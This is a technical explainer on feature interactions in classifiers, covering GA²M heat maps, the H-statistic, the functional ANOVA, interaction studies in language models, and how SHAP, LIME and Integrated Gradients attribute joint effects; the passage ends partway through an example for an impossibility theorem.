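Researchers call this a GA²M, short for a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. A heat map can show each pair term, with one feature along each axis and colours for the contribution at every combination of values. Here are three columns of a made-up heat map for bicycle rentals, with numbers in place of colours:

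| | 8 a.m. | 1 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 60 | −30 | 40 |
| Day off | −150 | 75 | −100 |

Suppose the curve for the hour adds 110 rentals at 8 a.m. On a working day the heat map adds another 60, for a total of 170. On a day off it subtracts 150, which leaves −40. The user can still check the sum, but the 60 is a joint effect of the hour and the type of day. Dividing an effect between the heat map and the two curves also requires a convention.

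With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so most methods keep only some of them. EBM software usually fits the one-feature curves first, then quickly screens for pairs that explain the remaining errors. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses a tabular foundation model to find promising interactions, including some among more than two features. With four of these interactions, an EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost across a collection of regression datasets. An average rank doesn't show the size of the differences, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen interactions can be enough to make an EBM competitive with XGBoost.

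A user still has to read the heat maps. Bike Sharing has 13 features in *BAM*'s version, so the default EBM setting allows 65 heat maps. *BAM* proposes a simpler pair term whose heat map has a single smooth peak or dip. Its small Titanic model has only three such terms. For one passenger, they contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to the log-odds of survival, and the bias is −0.010. The total is about −1.92, a probability of 13%. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, which lowers the score of adults in the cheaper classes.

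With 15 terms, this simpler model had an error of 66.0 on Bike Sharing, between the errors of the two EBMs. On California Housing its error was 0.589, higher than that of the EBM with curves only. One peak or dip per pair can capture a strong interaction, but it can be too simple to fit a feature's own effect when that effect has a complicated shape.

### Three or more features

Terms can also depend on more than two features. Refaeli and colleagues define a model of any order, where the order is the size of the largest group of features that a single term can depend on. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the order. Their version of Bike Sharing has 12 features, which form 66 pairs, 220 groups of three and 495 groups of four. Plotting a term for a group of three also takes a separate heat map for each value of the third feature.

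They trained sparse models, which contain only some of the possible groups, and tested them on 3,476 hours of rentals:

| Interaction order | Accuracy | More hours correct than the previous order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9163 | |
| 3 | 0.9180 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.9295 | 40 |

Six hours out of 3,476 is too small a difference to show that groups of three help. The gain at order four is more convincing, but along with the order, the researchers also raised the number of features that could be linked, directly or through shared partners, from four to five and then six. An order-two model with every possible pair scored 0.9232, better than the sparse order-three model. The order-four model labelled only 22 more hours correctly than the all-pairs model, and its certified explanations took much longer to compute.

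## Which classifiers are not additive, and how can one tell?

Most classifiers that people choose for their accuracy have interactions, because their training algorithms combine features wherever that helps fit the data. Earlier examples are machines with RBF or polynomial kernels and additive models with extra pair terms. The table lists other common families.

| Classifier | Term that breaks additivity | Exceptions |
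|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Product of the yes-or-no tests along a path | All tests use one feature, or effects match across branches |
| Random forest, deep boosted trees | Sum of many such products | The products cancel |
| Nearest neighbours | Whether a stored case is among the nearest | Rare |
| Quadratic discriminant | x_j x_k | The inverse covariance matrices agree outside the diagonal |
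| Bayesian network with links between features | log [P(x_k given x_j, +) / P(x_k given x_j, −)] | For example, the link is the same in both classes |
| Neural network with hidden layers | Nonlinear function of a weighted sum | Each hidden unit depends on one feature |

### Trees, neighbours and probability models

The tree described earlier tests whether a patient's temperature is above 38 °C and, only if it is, whether the oxygen saturation is below 94%. Suppose its score is 0 without a fever, 1 with a fever alone and 3 with a fever and low oxygen. If T and O are the answers to the two tests (1 for yes, 0 for no), the score is T + 2TO. The product TO makes the score non-additive, because low oxygen adds 2 points only if the patient has a fever. If the tree also tested oxygen in patients without a fever, and again added 2 points when it was low, the score would be T + 2O, which is additive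 even though every path tests two features.

In a random forest or a boosted ensemble, interactions in different trees can reinforce or cancel each other. Friedman and Popescu (2008) point out in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* that an ensemble can represent an interaction only if some of its paths use several features, but that such paths don't guarantee an interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a path with several correlated features may reflect only the features' separate effects. To find out whether an ensemble is additive, one has to test its total score.

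A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training cases and scores a new case by the share of positives among the k stored cases most similar to it. The squared distance to a stored case is a sum of one-feature terms, but whether that case is among the nearest depends on how its distance compares with the other cases' distances, and so on all the features together. With k = 1 and one stored case for each combination of two yes-or-no features, the classifier returns the four stored labels, whatever their pattern.

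Suppose a quadratic discriminant uses temperature and pulse, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class. The squared terms cancel, and apart from the prior the log-odds are (4/3) x_1 x_2. Neither reading alone is evidence for either class, but two high or two low readings together favour the positive class, and one high and one low favour the negative class.

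A link between features in a Bayesian network doesn't always break additivity. In the earlier hospital example, the nurse's note matched the thermometer 90% of the time in both classes, so the link's log ratio is log 1 = 0 and the score stays additive. If the note matched only 60% of the time in patients without pneumonia, the link would contribute log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 when the two signs agree and log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 when they disagree. The second difference would be 0.41 + 1.39 + 1.39 + 0.41, or about 3.6, so the note's contribution would depend on the thermometer reading.

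### Neural networks

A hidden unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. Adding is harmless, but the nonlinear function makes the effect of each input depend on the rest of the total. Take the ReLU unit

max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1)

For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the number after the comma is −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the unit outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. The second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. On these inputs, the unit's output equals the product x_1 x_2.

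One unit can make any number of features interact. For m yes-or-no features, max(0, x_1 + ... + x_m − (m − 1)) is 1 only when all of them are 1. The next layer combines the outputs of these units in the same way, so the effect of one interaction can depend on another.

Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different words, multiplies more directly. For each word, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each word it might draw on, two more lists called a key and a value. It multiplies the query by each key to get a weight, adjusts the weights so that they sum to 1, and multiplies each value by its weight. Even without the adjustment, the result is a product of three quantities that depend on the words. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these products and multiplies them again. Ignoring the adjustment and the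 other parts of the model, a term can contain three factors after one layer, nine after two and 27 after three. The adjustment adds more interactions, because it makes each weight depend on all the keys.

Networks can also learn interactions that the task doesn't require. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) describes small networks trained on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between two sources of variation. In the widest ReLU networks trained on those without one, the interaction was still distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. It was tiny, with a median share of 0.6%. Linear networks can't produce it at any width, because a linear function of additive inputs is additive.

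### Scores and labels

An additive score can sometimes produce the same labels as a score with interactions. The ReLU unit above computes logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The additive score x_1 + x_2 − 1.5 is positive for (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs, so it gives the same labels. If a hospital needs only the labels, it can replace the ReLU score with the additive one and get one contribution per feature.

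XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, has no such replacement. For any additive score,

g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) = g(0, 0) + g(1, 1)

because both sides equal 2b + f_1(0) + f_1(1) + f_2(0) + f_2(1). To give the labels of XOR, both scores on the left would have to be at or above the threshold and both on the right below it. The left side would then be larger than the right, which contradicts the equation. Curves of any shape in place of the weights wouldn't help, since the proof never uses the shape of f_1 or f_2.

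| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Second difference | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Additive score with the same labels | x_1 + x_2 − 1.5 | x_1 + x_2 − 0.5 | None |

With more features, labels can require an interaction even if no pair of features forms an XOR. Suppose an alarm sounds when a patient has both fever and low oxygen, or both chest pain and a fast pulse. Adding a symptom never turns the alarm off, so no pair forms an XOR. Now consider four patients with two symptoms each. The alarm sounds for fever with low oxygen and for chest pain with a fast pulse, but not for fever with chest pain or low oxygen with a fast pulse. Each symptom appears once in the first two patients and once in the last two, so an additive score would have the same total for both pairs. The labels require a larger total for the first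 pair, so no additive score can produce them.

### Additive in which features?

A score that is additive in the activations (outputs) of hidden units can compute XOR. Let two hidden units have activations h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1). The score h_1 − 2h_2 equals the XOR labels 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. It is additive in h_1 and h_2, but not in x_1 and x_2.

Most neural networks are additive in the activations that feed their last layer, because that layer is usually a weighted sum of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out, for example, whether they contain information about a text's topic. It is also additive in the activations it is trained on. A bar chart of the activations' contributions is exact for either model, but it doesn't show how much each input contributed. For the input (1,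 1), for example, the XOR chart would show +2 for the activation h_1 and −2 for the activation h_2, with no bar for either input.

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to make activations easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with only a few directions active for any one prompt. Many directions seem to correspond to a recognizable subject or property. Although the approximation is a sum, later layers can still make the directions interact.

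In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how close a language model is to additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active directions at one layer, removed random subsets of them and ran the rest of the model. They fitted a sum with one term per direction to the model's score for an answer, then tested the sum on new subsets. When they replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout of the same activations, the sum was exact apart from rounding. In the model itself, the sum left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained at the late layers they used for their main comparison. At the earliest layers they tested, it left 11% to 32%.

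This is partly because fewer layers remain after a late layer to combine the directions. In one of the three main models, however, interactions increased again near the end. The unexplained share also depends on the choice of directions. For a grammar task in the model Mistral-7B, it was 2.2% with the autoencoder's directions and 12.0% with random rotations of them, even though both sets describe the same part of the activations.

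Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added directions to steer a model. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions, all meant to improve a model's answers, on 1,400 exam questions. A sum of the separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced that to 39%. Accuracy counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, so some of the unexplained variation could come from answers that flip only when several small effects add up. Even so, testing each direction separately would be a poor way to predict how a combination affects accuracy.

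### Testing for interactions

The most direct test is to sample second differences for different pairs of features, at different values of the other features. A single second difference clearly larger than rounding error proves that the score isn't additive. If the classifier outputs probabilities, the test should use log-odds, because even logistic regression fails it on probabilities.

Zeros are weaker evidence. If an interaction shows up in 1% of the possible rectangles, 300 random ones will miss it about 5% of the time. When there are many features, it is impossible to test a pair at every setting of the others, so Tsang and colleagues compute each pair's second difference at two settings, once with the other features as they are in the case to be explained and once with them all at a baseline. For 30 features this takes 932 scores, because the pairs share many scores.

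They assume that mixed settings don't create additional interactions, which is often reasonable but can fail. One example is the score x_1 x_2 x_3 (1 − x_4), with every feature equal to 1 in the case and 0 at the baseline. The second difference for x_1 and x_2 is zero with the other features at their baseline values, because x_3 = 0, and also with them at their case values, because x_4 = 1. But it is 1 in the mixed setting where x_3 = 1 and x_4 = 0.

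In a neural network, examining the weights is a quicker way to find interactions. Tsang and colleagues look for features with strong connections to the same hidden unit, since features can interact only if some nonlinear unit depends on both.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how much of the joint effect of two features is an interaction. It uses partial dependence, the average score when some features are fixed and the others take the values they have in the data. Let F_j(x_j) be the partial dependence on feature j alone and F_jk(x_j, x_k) the partial dependence on features j and k together, each shifted to average zero. Then

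H²_jk = (sum of [F_jk − F_j − F_k]²) / (sum of F_jk²)

with both sums running over the cases in the data. If the two features don't interact, F_jk = F_j + F_k and H is zero.

For the product x_1 x_2, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, F_12 is x_1 x_2 − 1/4, F_1 is x_1/2 − 1/4, and F_2 is x_2/2 − 1/4. The difference F_12 − F_1 − F_2 equals (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2), which is always 1/4 or −1/4. Its average square is 1/16 and the average square of F_12 is 3/16, so their ratio, H², is 1/3.

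An interaction in a trained model may come from noise in the training data. To check, Friedman and Popescu train an additive model of two-leaf trees, use it to generate artificial outcomes without interactions, retrain the full model on them and compute H again. Repeating this shows how large H gets by chance. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 100 features, the method correctly identified a group of three interacting features and a separate interacting pair, and it found no interactions for the three features with additive effects. This check is useful for learning about the world, but an explanation of the classifier's own decisions has to account for an interaction even if it came from noise.

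H can also miss an interaction because it averages over the other features. Suppose the score is x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3, and x_3 is −1 or 1 equally often, independently of the other features. The interaction between x_1 and x_2 then averages to zero, so their H is zero. Friedman and Popescu's version of H for one feature against all the others would detect the interaction.

The opposite error is to rank a trivial interaction first. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applies H to a boosted model trained on simulated data with a known interaction between x_1 and x_2. The highest values went to two pairs of features that had no effect on the outcome, probably because H² is a fraction of the pair's own joint effect. When that effect is close to zero, a little noise can make up most of it. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole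 score instead when only influential interactions matter.

### How much of a score is additive?

The functional ANOVA measures how close a classifier's score is to additive, as a percentage. It splits the score with the ANOVA decomposition described earlier, extended so that a term for several features averages to zero over each of them. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the score, and the one-feature terms' share of that variance is the share that the best additive approximation can explain.

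This split can find large one-feature effects in a formula that seems to have none. If x_1 and x_2 are independent, with averages μ_1 and μ_2,

x_1 x_2 = μ_1 μ_2 + μ_2 (x_1 − μ_1) + μ_1 (x_2 − μ_2) + (x_1 − μ_1)(x_2 − μ_2)

The second and third terms each depend on one feature, and only the last is an interaction. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, these three terms have variances μ_2², μ_1² and 1.

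| Average of both features | Share of one-feature terms | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The function is x_1 x_2 in every row, and its second difference for steps of one unit is always 1. In the last row, raising x_1 by one unit adds x_2 to the score. There, x_2 is between 8 and 12 for most cases, so 10 is a good approximation for everyone. In the first row, x_2 is usually between −2 and 2, so no single number would be a good approximation. A percentage like this therefore depends on both the classifier and the cases it scores, and a hospital with different patients could get a different one.

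*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that formulas can easily mislead without this convention. Under the convention, if both inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, AND and OR have the same one-feature terms, and their interactions differ only in sign. The one-feature terms account for two thirds of the variance in each. XOR has no one-feature terms, so all its variance comes from the interaction. A programmer could write the same model with either an AND term or an OR term by adjusting the one-feature terms, and readers of the two versions would draw contradictory conclusions.

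Their algorithm computes the split for tree-based models. It starts with a table of the joint effects of two features, with one feature's values as rows and the other's as columns. It subtracts each row's average from the table and adds it to the row feature's own curve, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until all the averages are zero. The predictions don't change, because the algorithm only moves amounts from one term to another. For larger groups of features, it moves amounts to groups with one fewer feature, and repeats this down to single features.

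Another check uses each feature's total-order index, the share of variance that comes from the feature and all its interactions. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) notes that these indices sum to 1 only if the model is additive. For AND, each index is 2/3, and the sum is 4/3 because the interaction is counted once for each feature.

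The percentages are harder to interpret when features are correlated, because the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. In the extreme case where x_1 and x_2 are always equal, x_1 x_2 equals x_1², so no data could distinguish the interaction from a curve. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) builds on statistician Giles Hooker's 2007 generalization of the decomposition to correlated features. The generalized decomposition still produces separate terms, but they depend on how the features occur together.

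### Interactions in language models

For a language model, researchers usually treat each word or sentence as a feature that is either present or masked. They mask random subsets of the input, record the model's score and check how well a sum of one-feature terms predicts it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding interactions in long texts and includes this test. The table shows the share of variance in the score explained on new random masks.

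| Task | Length of input | One-feature terms | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 84% | 100% |
| | 32–63 words | 68% | 93% |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | 71% |
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 38% | 87% |
| | 64–127 sentences | 53% | 63% |
| Numerical questions about a text (DROP) | 32–63 words | 29% | 58% |

The effects of words in a review mostly add up, since each word of praise makes the review more positive. One exception is "never fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative, though neither word is praise by itself. HotpotQA has more interactions, probably because its questions require facts from different articles, and one fact is of little use without the other. In the longest reviews, even the fit with interactions leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.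 The model always gives the same score to the same masked text, so the unexplained part must be mostly interactions that the method didn't find.

Some interactions involve more than two words. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. An interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" was one of the strongest influences towards that answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original problem, which contains the same words.

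A text of 100 words has more than 10^30 possible groups of words, but only a few seem to matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that about 200 terms could reproduce what they could learn about a model's response to one input. The important interactions were also nested: when they removed one feature from an important group, the smaller group was also among the most important more than 80% of the time. *ProxySPEX* uses this nesting by fitting boosted trees to the model's scores, because each path in a tree adds one feature at a time. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. A fit with only one-feature terms stopped improving as they added data, so its errors came from missing interactions rather than too few examples.

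Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as features, switching off subsets of them in Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, whereas Ma and colleagues mostly found smaller interactions there. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because switching off a whole head differs from removing one direction, and accuracy depends on labels rather than scores.

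Other behaviour is close to additive. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put irrelevant text before a question, such as a list of ten animals before "Do you prefer the number 5 or the number 7?" To measure additivity exactly, they limited each position to two possible animals and ran all 1,024 lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, one-feature terms accounted for 87.3% of the variance in the log-odds of the answer, and pair terms brought the total to 96.8%. Additive models fitted to 16 language models, with four kinds of irrelevant text, explained a median of about 75% of the variance on new prompts. Some of the missing 25% may be error in estimating so many terms.

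The additive fit was good enough for Boix-Adsera and Tessler to find prompts that moved the probability of an answer in some models from almost 0 to almost 1, by combining animals whose separate effects were in the same direction. The effects may add up so well because animals in a list have little to do with one another or with the question. The result doesn't carry over to text whose meaning depends on combinations of words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example of "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word means that alone.

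Cues about a user seem to add up less well. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models respond to two kinds of user cues together and to each kind alone. Across three models, the combined shift away from a neutral response grew only 0.39 to 0.49 times as fast as the sum of the separate shifts. The cues may interact, but the result could also come from measuring only the size of each shift. A step north and a step east leave a walker about 1.4 steps from the start rather than 2, even though the steps add perfectly. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the directions of the shifts as well as their sizes.

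## What do SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients report for a non-additive classifier?

SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give each feature one number for any classifier. SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover each feature's contribution, relative to a reference, if the score is additive. When features interact, both methods also divide each joint effect among the features that produce it, so a feature's number combines its own effect with its shares of joint effects. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's scores near the case being explained, so its numbers omit whatever part of the score isn't linear there.

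### Three formulas

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, needs a score for cases in which only some features are known. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a group S keep the case's values and the others take values from background data, such as the training set. The SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = the sum, over all groups S without j, of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

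where |S| is the number of features in S. The difference v(S and j) − v(S) is the step in the average score when feature j joins the group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The SHAP value is therefore feature j's average step over every order of counting.

Integrated Gradients compares the case x with a single baseline case r. It follows the straight line from r to x and adds up the effect of feature j along the way:

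φ_j = (x_j − r_j) × ∫ ∂g/∂x_j (r + t(x − r)) dt, with t going from 0 to 1

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial cases z around x, runs the classifier on them and looks for the linear score that best imitates its outputs. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

the average of [g(z) − β_0 − β_1 z_1 − ... − β_m z_m]² + a penalty on large coefficients

The explanation is the list β_1 to β_m. These are slopes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients report amounts.

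The three methods give different numbers even for the linear pneumonia classifier from the first section. Suppose the hospital's patients have an average temperature of 37.8 °C and an average oxygen saturation of 96%, and 40% of them have a runny nose. The patient has a temperature of 39 °C, an oxygen saturation of 93% and a runny nose.

| | SHAP, from the hospital's patients | Integrated Gradients, from a healthy patient | LIME, without a penalty |
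|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.2 | −1.0 | |
| Temperature | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 per degree |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 per point below 98% |
| Runny nose | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.5 for "yes" |
| Final score | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

All three columns are correct. The SHAP column is LIME's slopes multiplied by the patient's distance from the hospital average, and the Integrated Gradients column is the same slopes multiplied by the patient's distance from the healthy patient.

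### Additive scores with curves

SHAP also recovers each feature's curve f_j, up to a constant, when the score is additive. Switching feature j from a background patient's value X_j to the case's value x_j adds f_j(x_j) − f_j(X_j), regardless of the order in which the features are switched. Averaging over the background patients gives f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), along with the matching result for Integrated Gradients, which gives f_j(x_j) − f_j(r_j), where r_j is the feature's baseline value.

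Standard SHAP software computes values close to those the theory predicts. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, trained an additive classifier on US census data and ran a common SHAP program on it. The SHAP values they plotted for one feature lay almost exactly on its true curve, which was a step function. Integrated Gradients would attribute no effect to that feature, because it integrates the slope, and a step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

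LIME matches the contributions only under narrower conditions. If the score is linear over the artificial cases and LIME uses no penalty, its slopes equal the weights. If f_j is curved and LIME draws the features independently, its slope for feature j is that of the straight line that best fits f_j near the case. For example, suppose a temperature curve is 0 up to 37 °C and then rises by 1 point per degree. For a patient at 37 °C, with artificial cases spread evenly on both sides, LIME reports 0.5 points per degree, which is wrong for both a rise and a fall in temperature. Yes-or-no features don't have this problem, because a straight line can fit their two values exactly.

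### Correlated features

Another way to define v(S) is as a conditional expectation, which averages the score over cases that share the known values instead of drawing the unknown features independently of those values. This definition can give the wrong contributions even for an additive score.

In the earlier hospital example, logistic regression gave fever a weight of 2.77 and the nurse's note that a patient feels hot a weight of 0. Half of the 200 patients had a fever, but 90% of those who felt hot did. For a patient with both signs, the average of the fever term depends on what we know:

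| Known | Average of the fever term |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 |
| Only the note | 2.50 |
| Fever, with or without the note | 2.77 |

The note adds 1.11 if we count it first and nothing if we count it second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.55, and fever's is 0.83. If we instead replace features independently, fever gets 1.39 and the note gets 0, as the classifier's weights imply.

Bordt and von Luxburg derive SHAP values for the score x_1 + x_2, where both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. With conditional expectations, the SHAP value of x_1 is (1 + ρ/2) x_1 − (ρ/2) x_2. If ρ = 0.8 and the case is (1, 0), the SHAP values are 1.4 and −0.4, so x_2 counts against the outcome even though it is at its average. If the features are independent, both definitions of v(S) agree and SHAP recovers the curves.

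Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should ever credit a feature that the classifier doesn't use, and Kumar and colleagues describe both sides. A lender's classifier might use postcodes as a stand-in for race, and an auditor would want the explanation to reveal that. Conditional expectations can reveal it by giving credit to race, while independent replacement never credits a feature that the classifier ignores. But independent replacement creates combinations of feature values that may never occur, so a dishonest developer can build a classifier that discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates. Such a classifier needs interactions, because in an additive score a feature has the same effect in both kinds of case.

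### One number for a joint effect

If a score has interactions, changing one feature's baseline can change another feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with Integrated Gradients for the product x_1 x_2 at (1, 1). The table adds an additive score for comparison and lists the attributions for x_1 and then x_2.

| Score | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x_1 + 3x_2 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 |
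| x_1 x_2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

The baseline value of x_2 is 0 in both columns. Its attribution stays at 3 in the additive score but doubles in the product, because when x_1 is already at 1, the whole change comes from x_2.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they share a baseline. For x_1² x_2 at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x_1 two thirds and x_2 one third, while SHAP gives each one half. This is because SHAP only sets features to 0 or 1, where x_1² equals x_1, while Integrated Gradients uses the values in between.

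In a more extreme example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is the product of d independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the average score is zero, so v(S) is zero for every group except the full one. Every feature then gets a SHAP value of f(x)/d, where f(x) is the score. With values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each SHAP value is 1/3, although one feature is a hundred times as large as another. This makes some sense, because replacing any one of the three with its average would reduce the score to zero. But the SHAP values don't show which feature was unusual.

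The problem shrinks when the averages are far from zero, because the product is then close to additive, as the functional ANOVA showed. For x_1 x_2 with independent features that average μ_1 and μ_2, the SHAP value of x_1 is

μ_2 (x_1 − μ_1) + ½ (x_1 − μ_1)(x_2 − μ_2)

If both averages are 10 and the case is (12, 11), the values are 21 and 11. Only 1 point of each comes from the interaction.

When features interact, duplicating one feature can also change another feature's share of the score. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of x_2 to the table. For an additive score with independent x_1 and x_2, conditional SHAP splits x_2's share between the two copies and leaves x_1's share unchanged. For the product x_1x_2 at (1, 1), with both averages at zero, Kumar and colleagues' formulas raise x_1's share from 1/2 to 2/3 and give each copy 1/6. This makes x_1 look more important even though the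 classifier's output is the same for every possible case.

On real data, the methods can even disagree about signs. Gosiewska and Biecek applied LIME and SHAP to the random forest's prediction for the two-year-old boy on the Titanic:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 |

Interactions between age and class are one reason for the mismatch. Another may be that LIME's numbers are slopes. The data codes male as 0 and female as 1, so a positive slope for sex would mean that women were more likely to survive, and a negative slope for age would mean that older people were less likely to survive. Both would be compatible with SHAP's signs for a young boy.

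### How common are interactions in explanations?

Gosiewska and Biecek tried to measure how often a list of separate contributions leaves out an interaction between features. They trained four models on each of 28 two-class datasets: a random forest and three boosted-tree models, with maximum depths of one, two and three. They explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in total, with a method that shows two features as a single bar when their interaction is larger than the separate effect of either feature.

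They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. Their own tables add up to 2,036 explanations, or 36%:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 (51%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 (46%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 (33%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 (15%) |

The last row should be zero, because boosted trees of depth one are additive. Four datasets account for 192 of the 205. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the nonzero result to correlations between features. Correlations could explain it if the method used conditional expectations, as its formulas do. But its pseudocode appears to overwrite a feature's value in every row and average the outputs, and that procedure finds no interactions in an additive score, however correlated the features are.

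The false alarms could come from explaining probabilities instead of log-odds. Boosted classifiers add up their trees in log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability creates interactions. The Titanic example uses probabilities, but the paper doesn't state the scale for the benchmark. Rounding errors could also be the cause, because the method compares an interaction only with the effects of the same two features. If the model ignores both features, a difference in the last decimal place could count as an interaction. This might be why, on one dataset, all 50 explanations of the additive model contained exactly one interaction.

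The benchmark shows that interactions become more common as models become more able to represent them. It is weaker evidence of how misleading the simple lists are, because it counts an interaction between two unimportant features as much as one that determines the prediction.

### Testing the methods against known contributions

Explanations of an additive model can be checked directly against the model's true contributions when these are known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) does this for 2,000 random formulas and for models trained on real data. Its definition of "feature-additive" allows terms with several features. It compares each explanation with the true contributions by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists have the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for spline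 models and neural networks. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features.

| Dataset | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Splines | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Splines | 0.000 | – | 0.781 |
| | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 |
| FICO (credit) | Splines | 0.003 | – | 0.949 |
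| | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 |

SHAP recovers the true contributions almost perfectly here, as the theory predicts. SHAPR did worse, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. But SHAPR estimates conditional expectations, which mix the contributions of correlated features even in an additive model, so a good estimate should differ from the true contributions.

LIME's poor results are partly due to how it was scored. Carmichael and Scheirer turned its slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. The temperature curve is 0 up to 37 °C and rises by 1 point per degree after that, so at 39 °C the slope is 1 and the product is 39 points, instead of the true 2. LIME's slope is still right as a measure of how much another degree would add.

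All the methods did worse on random formulas with more features and more interactions. When several features share a term, the test adds up their attributions and compares only the total with the truth. Exact SHAP values always have the right total, so SHAP probably did worse because of sampling error. The test also can't detect a misleading division of the total among the features, which is the main difficulty with interactions.

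### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about what a person can learn about a model from the numbers alone. It covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers sum to the case's score minus the average score over the baseline data. They call a method linear if, for an additive score, the number for feature j is the one that the method would give if f_j were the whole model. SHAP with independent replacement has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. LIME has neither in general.

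Suppose a doctor sees such a list and has to decide whether the score would rise or fall if the patient's temperature went up slightly. More generally, the person has to choose between two descriptions of how the score behaves when feature j moves by at most δ. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

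specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, so no rule for reading the numbers has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two temperature curves show why. Both measure contributions from a baseline of 37 °C.

| Temperature | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 38.5 °C | 1.5 | 2.5 |
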